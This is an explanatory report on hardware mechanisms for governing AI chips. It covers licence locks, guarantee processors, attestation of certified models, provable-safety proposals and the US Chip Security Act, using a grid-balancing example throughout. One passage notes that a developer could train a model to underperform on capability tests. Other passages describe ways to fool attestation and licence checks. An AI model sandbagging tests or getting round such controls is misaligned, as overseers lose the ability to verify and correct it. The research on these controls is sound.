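The quickest option is a firmware update. Petrie proposed it in 2024 as a way to add licensing to chips that customers already owned, ideally within a year. He expected the programming to be simpler than for the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. The chip needs three security features. It has to check the maker's signature on its firmware, as the H100 already does. It has to reject older versions of the firmware, which are genuinely signed but don't check for a licence (rollback protection). It also needs memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't rewrite, to hold the chip's identity and the number of the last licence it used.

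Nvidia also mentions rollback protection in its product brief for the H100. That needs some secure memory, so Petrie infers that the chip has all three features. He could not tell how much of that memory is free, and guesses at tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits could accept thirty-day licences for almost five years, weekly ones for fourteen months or daily ones for two months. Shorter licences would therefore give an authority quicker control but use up the memory sooner. If a chip lacks enough memory, Petrie would instead have it send a fresh request containing random data, as in his later design.

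The owners of existing chips would have little reason to install a firmware lock. Petrie suggests governments could require the update, or make it a condition of keeping a warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. The chip would then send a signed statement that it had the new firmware and could not revert to the old version.

Petrie's 2025 design needs new chips. Firmware does the check in only a few places, where a skilled attacker might defeat it, so Petrie would scatter thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like the H100. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. The chip's results will be wrong if even a few blocks stay locked, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without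 damaging the circuits around them.

Every block generates its own random number and keeps its own counter, so with 1,000 blocks per chip, the authority would have to produce ten million signatures to renew a cluster of 10,000 chips. Petrie estimates that the random numbers would take up only about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for the whole cluster. But he admits that operators of disconnected data centres may not want to let even that much data leave, since somebody could hide stolen data in it.

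He would also mix several types of block, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not defeat them all. One type uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, someone programs each block with 10,000 secret bits and gives the authority a copy. To renew the licence, the authority has to supply the bits at 50 positions that the block picks at random. Each licence reveals at most 50 bits, so an attacker who had seen 100 licences could know up to half the secret. That attacker would still have to guess about 25 bits, which takes around 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, attempts. If the block imposes a one-second delay on each attempt, the guessing takes about a year.

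Building the public key into the circuits prevents anyone, including the chip's owner, from replacing it. If the authority lost every copy of its signing key, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With the firmware version, the chipmaker could sign an update containing a new public key. That would help in an emergency, but the regulator would have to trust the chipmaker.

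RAND, an American research institute, published a third approach in a 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. The paper discusses two ways to limit uses of US-designed chips in support of export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe the paper's licensing scheme as a combination of a licence, a meter and a throttle. The throttle could shut the chip down, slow it down, or restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

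Whether a slowdown is gentler than a shutdown depends on the job. If an unlicensed chip kept 1 per cent of its speed, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100, and a month's training would take more than eight years. A company could still use the chips to retrieve files or finish a small calculation. But a system that balances a power grid and normally responds in one second would take a hundred, which is far too slow. Its operator would need the same backup as after a complete shutdown.

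RAND's approach could reuse counters already built into chips. Ansari reports that the H100 can count arithmetic operations, memory access, power and traffic between chips, and that RAND proposed adding logic to set the counters' limits according to a licence. This would be the cheapest of the metering designs Ansari compares, but he considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. He suggests using the counters first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

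A firmware lock might be good enough for the grid company, because the regulator can inspect its control room. Thousands of security blocks make more sense for chips that inspectors will never see.

### Intel's paid locks

Commercial chips have had licence locks before. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who criticises the RAND and CNAS schemes, likens them to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and software. Rohlf also notes that Intel had already tried switching hardware features on and off remotely. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system in commercial use.

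Intel sold some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with certain features disabled, and customers paid to enable them. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists accelerators for compression and encryption among these features, along with SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. TweakTown reported that customers could choose between metered use and a one-off activation. The metered plan more closely resembles a renewable chip licence.

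The comparison is limited because On Demand locked only optional extras. An unlicensed Xeon still worked as an ordinary processor, whereas a governed AI chip without a licence would lose most or all of its usefulness. Intel also appears to have abandoned On Demand. TechSpot reports that the company archived the project's code on 10 November 2025, and Killian found no sign of the feature in the newer Xeon 6 processors. He blames customers' dislike of paying again for hardware they had already bought, but that is a guess, and it doesn't show that the lock was insecure. If customers did resent a lock on a few accelerators, it will be harder to persuade them to accept one on the whole chip.

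### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The locks described so far control how much a chip computes, and FlexHEG would also control what it computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions that enter or leave. It can encrypt the data, sign statements about the work and, if its rules require it, stop the AI chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

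The enclosure needs its own power, since a thief could otherwise unplug it and work on it undisturbed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests batteries, among other options. It also suggests a self-destruct device that a circuit sets off when the power fails, perhaps using nanothermite, an explosive-like powder that burns extremely hot. A grid company would have to rule out this device, because a long blackout could destroy the chips the company uses to balance the grid.

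The guarantee processor's rules are in its firmware, so an authority could change them without replacing the hardware. Depending on the setup, the power to change them could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of governments that have to agree. One possible rule would require a current operating licence only for some work, such as jobs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or more.

That rule would be easy to evade if each enclosure counted only its own work. The thirty-day run above totals 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but only 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> on each chip, far below the limit. The guarantee processors therefore have to exchange signed messages and add up the work across the cluster. They could then produce a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

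An off-switch only lets an authority turn a whole chip on or off. FlexHEG could block one job and allow another on the same chip, or collect evidence without blocking anything. It could also restrict a model to approved devices and require safeguards to run alongside it. For the grid company, the regulator could in principle allow the tested balancing model while blocking other large workloads.

FlexHEG could still shut a chip off. To keep security fixes and rules up to date, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, say, and block the chip if none arrived. A utility could therefore lose its AI through a missed update even if no rule required it to have a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible basic rules, and emergency grid control would be a natural choice. The exemption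 would not help much unless it also covered missed updates.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself, adding it to existing machines, or imitating parts of it in firmware and software. For strong guarantees, they prefer to modify the network interface controller, which connects a machine to others in the cluster. A guarantee processor there would have direct access to the AI chip's data, so it wouldn't have to rely on the chip to report its own activity accurately. Another company might also be able to build it without the chipmaker's help.

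They also describe a simpler combination that needs no new hardware. Ordinary software would record what the chips did, auditors would check the records, and the authority would renew the chips' licences only if the auditors were satisfied. This suits a sector regulator quite well. A grid company could submit its logs every month, and renewal would depend on evidence about the AI system as well as the chips. The weakness is the software, which an owner can alter much more easily than signed firmware.

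The 2024 memo described it as essential that nobody could bypass the checks without destroying the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering. The fuller report of April 2025 has the same goal but says early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. It also says some rules would be hard to enforce with any hardware. For example, a guarantee processor could require capability tests during training and halt a model that scored too high, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests.

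Ansari raises two engineering problems with relying on a single guarantee processor. It is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but if it fails or an attacker defeats it, nothing else enforces the rules. It could also slow the AI chip down, since all the chip's traffic has to pass through it. Ansari found no published work on how large the slowdown would be.

### What engineers have built so far

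The 2024 memo set a goal of demonstrating convincing FlexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype, an added component that measures an AI chip's power use from outside. Power use gives a rough idea of how heavily a chip is being used, but a full guarantee processor would also need access to the data. A chip needs a trustworthy meter to detect reliably when its allowance has run out, but Ansari's April 2026 survey still classes on-chip metering as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

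Nvidia has meanwhile released related products. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the company was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification, and would send inspectors to check the chips in person. Both measures are meant to keep chips out of restricted countries. Fleet Intelligence checks where a chip is, which could inform a decision about renewing a licence, but it is not a licensing system.

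Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched with more than 100 industry partners, is more closely related to FlexHEG. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*, reported that it can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds. According to Nvidia, the platform combines OpenShell and Sentry software with security functions built into its BlueField-4 chip. OpenShell denies an agent access by default, grants only the permissions its task needs, and enforces them outside the agent's own process, where the model's output can't affect them.

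The grid company could use such a system to let its balancing model send instructions to batteries but not to substations. Like FlexHEG, the system separates the rules from the AI they restrain. The main difference is that the company deploying the agents would choose the rules and could presumably relax them, whereas a regulator's lock has to keep working even if the owner wants to remove it.

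## Can hardware show that the AI running on it is the one that was certified?

A chip licence can stay valid after the grid company swaps in a model that the regulator never tested. To detect the swap, the regulator needs evidence of what is on the chips, which attestation can supply if the chip's signed statement covers the model and its safeguards as well as the firmware.

### Matching a model to its test results

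The method relies on a hash, a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. If one of a model's billions of weights changes, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The certifier records the hash of the model it tested, and anyone can later check whether another file has the same one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that ties a model's fingerprint to its test results. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that should keep out even the machine's owner. The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads encrypted tests, and neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the tests to the score. The statement then goes into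 a public log.

If the grid regulator kept such a log, starting up the balancing system might go like this:

1. The company switches on its machine and asks the regulator for permission to start. The regulator replies with a random number, so the company can't reuse an old statement.
2. The processor computes hashes of the firmware and software as they load.
3. That software loads the balancing model, its written instructions and the program that limits its commands, and computes a fingerprint of each.
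4. The chip signs a statement containing all these fingerprints and the random number.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the chipmaker's records, checks the random number, and compares the fingerprints with those of the certified system.
6. If everything matches, the regulator issues a thirty-day chip licence. Otherwise the system stays off.

The third step needs the most care because the hardware measures only the software it starts, and that software, the loader, measures the model. A loader could be written to report the certified fingerprint while running a different model, so the regulator has to inspect the loader as well as the model. Schnabl and colleagues would publish their loader with instructions that let anyone rebuild it and compare the result.

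Even a perfect statement from one machine doesn't show that the machine controls the batteries. The company could keep a certified system running to show the regulator and use another to dispatch power. The prototype offers a way to prevent this by attaching a signed statement to every answer, linking that answer to the model, the question and the audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use these statements in court to prove which model was driving. Grid batteries could likewise be set to reject any command without one.

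The delay might be tolerable for commands sent every few seconds. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that producing a signed statement took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5. But Ansari found no major provider selling a certificate that covers each answer from start to finish, and judges that the idea still needs research and development.

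The *Attestable Audits* prototype was also expensive. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), compared with $0.12 for the same model on an unprotected graphics processor. The protection itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold difference came from not using a graphics processor.

### From one chip to a rack

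AI chips with built-in protection have since made the penalty much smaller. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that, in tests on the company's Blackwell chips, protection reduced the output of a 397-billion-parameter model by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the workload. The 98 per cent of normal performance that Nvidia advertises is therefore close to the best case.

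The protection also covers more hardware than it once did. At first, Nvidia's H100 protected work on a single chip. Nvidia later added a mode for machines with eight H100s or H200s, which attests all eight processors and the four switches between them but leaves the links between processors unencrypted. Blackwell machines encrypt those links. Nvidia says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends one trusted execution environment across a rack of 72 graphics processors and can attest the firmware, drivers and running workload as well as the chips. It also supports sites with no outside connection, which would help a control room that stays off the internet. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform has entered production.

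One such rack could hold an entire deployed copy of a large model, whereas the largest training runs would fill hundreds of racks. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues listed protected environments that span many machines as an open research question, so in this respect a regulator would find it easier to verify deployment than training.

In a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed problems that remain unsolved for the rack: inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards and the difficulty of binding separate components into one trusted system. Without that binding, a doctored machine could pass the regulator's request to a genuine chip elsewhere and return that chip's answer, so every signature would be valid even though the regulator had checked the wrong machine.

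The grid company would also have to choose its supplier carefully. Ansari found that none of the model services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gives customers attested inference through its standard interface. The company could instead rent protected machines from a cloud provider and run its own copy of the model, but it might have to rent more than it needs. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* requires users of its protected containers to assign every graphics processor in a server to one virtual machine, so a model that needed two processors would occupy all eight in an eight-processor server.

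A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a given model produced a given answer, without revealing the model or requiring trust in the chip. Ansari reports that producing such proofs for the most capable models takes orders of magnitude more computation than is commercially viable, so attestation is the practical option for now.

### The same fingerprint, different behaviour

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that a remote system launched with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. This evidence is narrow, and it depends on the quality of the environment, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the hardware maker. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't show what the operator feeds the model afterwards.

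The approved software may also work poorly. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a particular guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs or outputs, ran before each response. They simulated 210 attacks that altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response, and their checks detected all of them. But one of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test, so a user could receive valid proof that the guardrail ran and still be shown unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

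Jin and colleagues' system doesn't measure the agent itself, which the developer loads later and keeps private. A dishonest developer can practise against the public guardrail until harmful answers get through. If the agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest allowing developers to add only text prompts.

The grid regulator would face a similar choice about how much of the system to fingerprint. The table compares a fingerprint of the model's weights with one of the whole system, including its instructions, permissions and supporting software.

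| What changes | Does the weights fingerprint still match? | Does the whole-system fingerprint still match? |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | No | No |
| Staff rewrite the model's instructions | Yes | No |
| The model gains control of substations | Yes | No |
| An engineer installs a security fix in a driver | Yes | No |
| Extreme weather produces unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes |

With the narrower fingerprint, the company could connect a certified battery controller to substations and keep its certificate, while with the broader one, a routine security fix would void the certificate. A company that updates its system every week would then need 52 approvals a year, and might put off urgent fixes to avoid the paperwork. Neither fingerprint detects the last change in the table, because that change happens in the world and leaves the approved system as it was.

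Compression causes a subtler mismatch between the model tested and the model deployed. Schnabl and colleagues let an auditor test a compressed copy of a model as an approximation of the full version that the developer deploys. In their trial, the compressed copy scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full version 58.9 per cent, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The signed statements can prove where the compressed copy came from, but not that its test results apply to the full version.

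A regulator could approve a range of planned updates in advance, as some already do for medical software. It could also require one small part of the system to stay the same and let the rest vary. For the grid company, that part might be a program that limits what any model can tell the batteries to do. Such a program would be simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves, which is much better than testing it.

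### Chips that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful chips should run a program only if it carries a mathematical proof that it meets an agreed specification. They compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy experts before it sells a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically. Unlike a fingerprint check, which identifies the program, this check would establish something about how the program behaves.

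The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Suppose one of the grid company's batteries can safely charge or discharge at up to 50 megawatts. The AI requests a power level, r, with positive numbers for discharging and negative numbers for charging. A short program turns the request into a command:

- If r is greater than 50, send 50.
- If r is less than −50, send −50.
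- Otherwise, send r.

The specification is that the command always lies between −50 and 50, whatever the AI requests. The proof checks each line. The first line sends 50 and the second sends −50, both of which are within the limits. The program reaches the third line only if r is neither above 50 nor below −50, so r is already within the limits. These cases cover every possible number.

The developer supplies the program and proof together, and a checker in the chip verifies each step of the proof before the program runs. If someone changed the first line to send 500, the proof would have to show that 500 is no greater than 50, so the checker would reject it. The checker would also catch a mistake that a reader might miss. A special value that computers use to mean "not a number" fails both comparisons, so it would get past the third line. The proof would fail until the programmer handled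 that case.

Proof-carrying code would also make weekly updates easier. The company could rewrite this program as often as it liked without an official approving each new version, as long as each came with a valid proof that it met the same specification.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to inspect. An untrusted AI could then write both the program and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

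Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof of safety will control AI that is far more capable than people. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This holds for a mathematical description of the computer, but the AI would run on a real machine and could exploit something the description left out.

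Neural networks are a more immediate difficulty because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems deployed under their scheme won't be neural networks. AI would learn how to do a task, and other tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that a verifier could handle. They also allow a neural network to stay in place if it supplies a proof that each action it recommends is safe. The battery limiter is a similar but simpler arrangement. The balancing model behind it can be as opaque as the company likes, because the limiter's proof holds for any request.

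### What counts as safe, and in which world?

The limiter's proof doesn't rule out a blackout. Discharging 50 megawatts into a grid that already has too much power meets the specification but makes the surplus worse. To rule that out, the proof has to cover how the grid responds to commands.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, set out a framework for this. It has three components, which for the grid might look like this:

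- The specification states which effects are acceptable. It might require the chance of the grid's frequency leaving a safe range in any hour to be below one in a million.
- The world model describes mathematically how power stations, lines and customers respond to the AI's commands, and how uncertain those responses are.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a firm limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

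The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose the grid model takes one step a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each. Over a day, or 86,400 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 92 per cent. Over a thirty-day licence, it falls to about 7 per cent. The actual chance could be much higher, because many modelling errors would do no harm. But a 99 per cent guarantee for thirty days would require an error rate of about one in 260 million at each step.

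This suggests an objection to the whole programme, which is that describing the world accurately and defining harm precisely are harder than producing the proof. Both may be impossible for systems that deal with people, markets or public health. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies.

They answer that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, which implies that accurate models are possible. This argument doesn't help the grid company much, since a mediocre controller can cause a blackout without planning anything. Third, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a world model, but it doesn't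 show that anyone can make the assumptions accurate enough.

The case for formal specifications is stronger for narrow systems. Engineers already write them for collision avoidance in robots and for some medical device software. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can make "don't hit anyone" precise for the car as a whole. A grid operator has similar advantages because it already measures frequency, voltage and overloaded lines.

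A chatbot is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harmful" advice has no sharp boundary and that whether advice does harm can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable AI optimises for it. They suggest starting with simpler goals, including DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time. The time limit on the chips would be a formally verified licence.

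### Cheaper proofs don't write specifications

Using AI to write proofs, which looked like the most speculative part of the programme in 2023, has advanced quickly. That year, Tegmark and Omohundro cited AI that could prove 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems, and hoped that AI would soon be able to verify software automatically. By late 2026, AI was writing machine-checked proofs of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

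This matters most where a specification already exists. It took people what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort" to build and verify seL4, a small operating-system core. If AI can do such work with little effort, a regulator could reasonably demand proofs for the battery limiter, the program that loads the model, and the firmware that checks the licence. New proofs for every update would also become practical.

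Mathematicians, however, give AI problems that are already stated exactly. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI to run a power grid safely. AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, but people still have to decide which one they want. Proofs that are easy to produce could even make a poor specification more dangerous, since officials may trust a system more once it has a proof.

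### Deciding whether harm occurred

Some judgements must therefore wait until after the AI has run. Attestation can show that an AI agent kept to its approved tools, but not whether it did harm, so *Resourced Authority* leaves findings of harm to an audit or a court-like process. The parties can challenge and appeal those findings.

These findings would inform a system of public control in which people affected by an AI agent regularly contribute money towards either authorising or halting it. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100 and beat one objector who gives 36 and scores 36, even though the supporters give only 20 in total. A separately certified safety limit overrides any vote.

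*Resourced Authority* rates an AI that allocates a grid's resources as a strong fit for this system, partly because it is easy to tell whether the grid stayed up. That is true, but knowing that an outage happened doesn't show whether the AI or a fallen power line caused it. The paper also counts the AI's effects as reversible. Power can come back within hours, but a blackout in a cold spell can kill people, and the paper itself excludes irreversible harm from this kind of vote.

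Attested facts would still have legal weight. The company would post a bond and forfeit it if an authorised run did harm. It would owe nothing more if attestation showed that it had stayed within its authorised limits, but its liability would be uncapped if it had exceeded them. The bond would go only to harmed people who had paid to oppose the AI, so a hospital that lost power but had not joined the vote would get none of it.

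## Do any laws or bills already require this?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to make an AI system's permission to run depend on a certificate or licence for its chip, though several measures include one or two parts of such a requirement. The closest American bill, the Chip Security Act, was about to pass Congress on 9 December 2026. It covers the location of exported chips, so it would not affect a grid company in Texas. The European Union has one law that requires checks on high-risk AI and another that can require security certificates for some hardware, but neither makes the AI's approval depend on the hardware's certificate.

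### From a short bill to the defence bill

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips to China. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced AI chip have some form of location verification before export. Licensed exporters would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

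The department would then have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing ("workload verification") and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. If the department found any of these appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years. A regulator might have learned something about the AI on a chip from workload verification, and a way to change how an illegally acquired chip functions would have been a technical lock.

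The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to none, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military, as quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). On 28 June, Huizenga's office prepared another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

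Each revision gave the department more time or more discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions and attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure, though that is an assumption. The table also includes the June version.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
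| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether it has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits the department's own recommendations |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | The department may require them |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Adopting further mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

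On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the wide-ranging defence bill for fiscal year 2027, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Chip Security Act was therefore not yet law on 9 December. The June amendment describes in detail how it would work, but negotiators may have changed the wording since.

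If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, the department would have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would have until the end of 2028 to finish the study of further mechanisms, and until the end of 2030 to require any of them. The amendment limits the first rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so that rule could not require new inventions.

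### Three ways to account for a chip

The June amendment defines "chip security mechanism" so broadly that the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The department could accept any of three methods, or any other method it found convincing, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

One method is a periodic audit, in which someone visits the data centre and counts the chips, but this shows only where the chips are that day. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be surprise visits, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian example moved his chips after inspectors had seen them.

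Another is a periodic statement from a company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, although it comes from the company and isn't signed by the chip. An American company or its subsidiary can make the statement if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department can also accept statements from other organisations it considers reliable. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so these statements alone could cover a large share of the chips abroad.

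The third method is a location ping, in which a chip responds to a message from a trusted computer at a known place. It is the only one of the three that uses the chip itself. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, calls it the toughest option.

### How a delay limits distance

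The trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and stops the timer. No signal can travel faster than light. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is therefore no further away than

d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back.

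Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets its reply in 8 milliseconds. The greatest possible distance is

300,000 × 0.008 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometres.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and even light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in another building in Kuala Lumpur, or in another country within the 1,200 kilometres, because the test is much better at ruling places out than at showing exactly where the chip is.

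Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which would reduce the limit to 800 kilometres. A cautious verifier would still use the full speed of light, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air almost that fast.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a delay can only make the chip seem further away. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the chip may be far away or the network may just be busy. A 30-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Every millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature also adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so the method needs a quick signature and a server fairly near the chip's supposed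 location. Each server's result places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

All of this depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. The chip's owner can also disconnect it, which leaves no reply to time. Under an offline licence, a disconnected chip stops when its allowance runs out. The June amendment would let the department require a report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's whereabouts, after allowing time for repairs, but it would not make the chip stop.

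A location ping would add little for the grid company's regulator, because a reply from the right place would not show which model was balancing the grid.

### What the Act leaves out

The June amendment explicitly does not direct the Commerce Department to require any feature that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Future of Life Institute had asked for geofencing, which disables a chip outside its approved area.

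*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a draft of the Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker. Read literally, it means the Act doesn't order the department to require a kill switch, but it leaves open whether the department could choose to. Elsewhere, the amendment lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after its study and preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A chipmaker would probably argue in court that Congress meant to rule out kill switches altogether.

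The study has also become narrower. The June version no longer lists workload verification or methods of altering illegally acquired chips. Officials could still include them, because the study covers tamper prevention and any other method the department thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. They would have to examine the effect on performance and the risk of creating new security holes. They would also have to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale, which would help anyone designing a chip licence.

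The requirements leave out some high-stakes AI because they don't apply to chips in the United States, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, or central processors. An American grid company is therefore exempt whatever hardware it uses. A German one that imported a rack of Nvidia chips would need some way to account for them, but not for an industrial computer running a small balancing model in its control room. The department may also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

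The Act would create a legal rule about where exported chips are, but it would not require a laboratory to certify the chips' security or require the chips to have a lock.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade body for American chipmakers, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee vote. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine foreign trust in American chips. SIA also signed a joint letter with CCIA and other industry associations asking Congress to have experts from industry and NIST evaluate the technology before it wrote any requirement into law.

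The June version partly addresses these objections. It requires an assessment of feasibility and cost before the first rule, calls for wide consultation, and allows audits and company statements, neither of which needs an on-chip mechanism. The argument that the technology is untested now applies mainly to pings, which the department may never require.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia belongs to the association that had called the mandates potentially infeasible.

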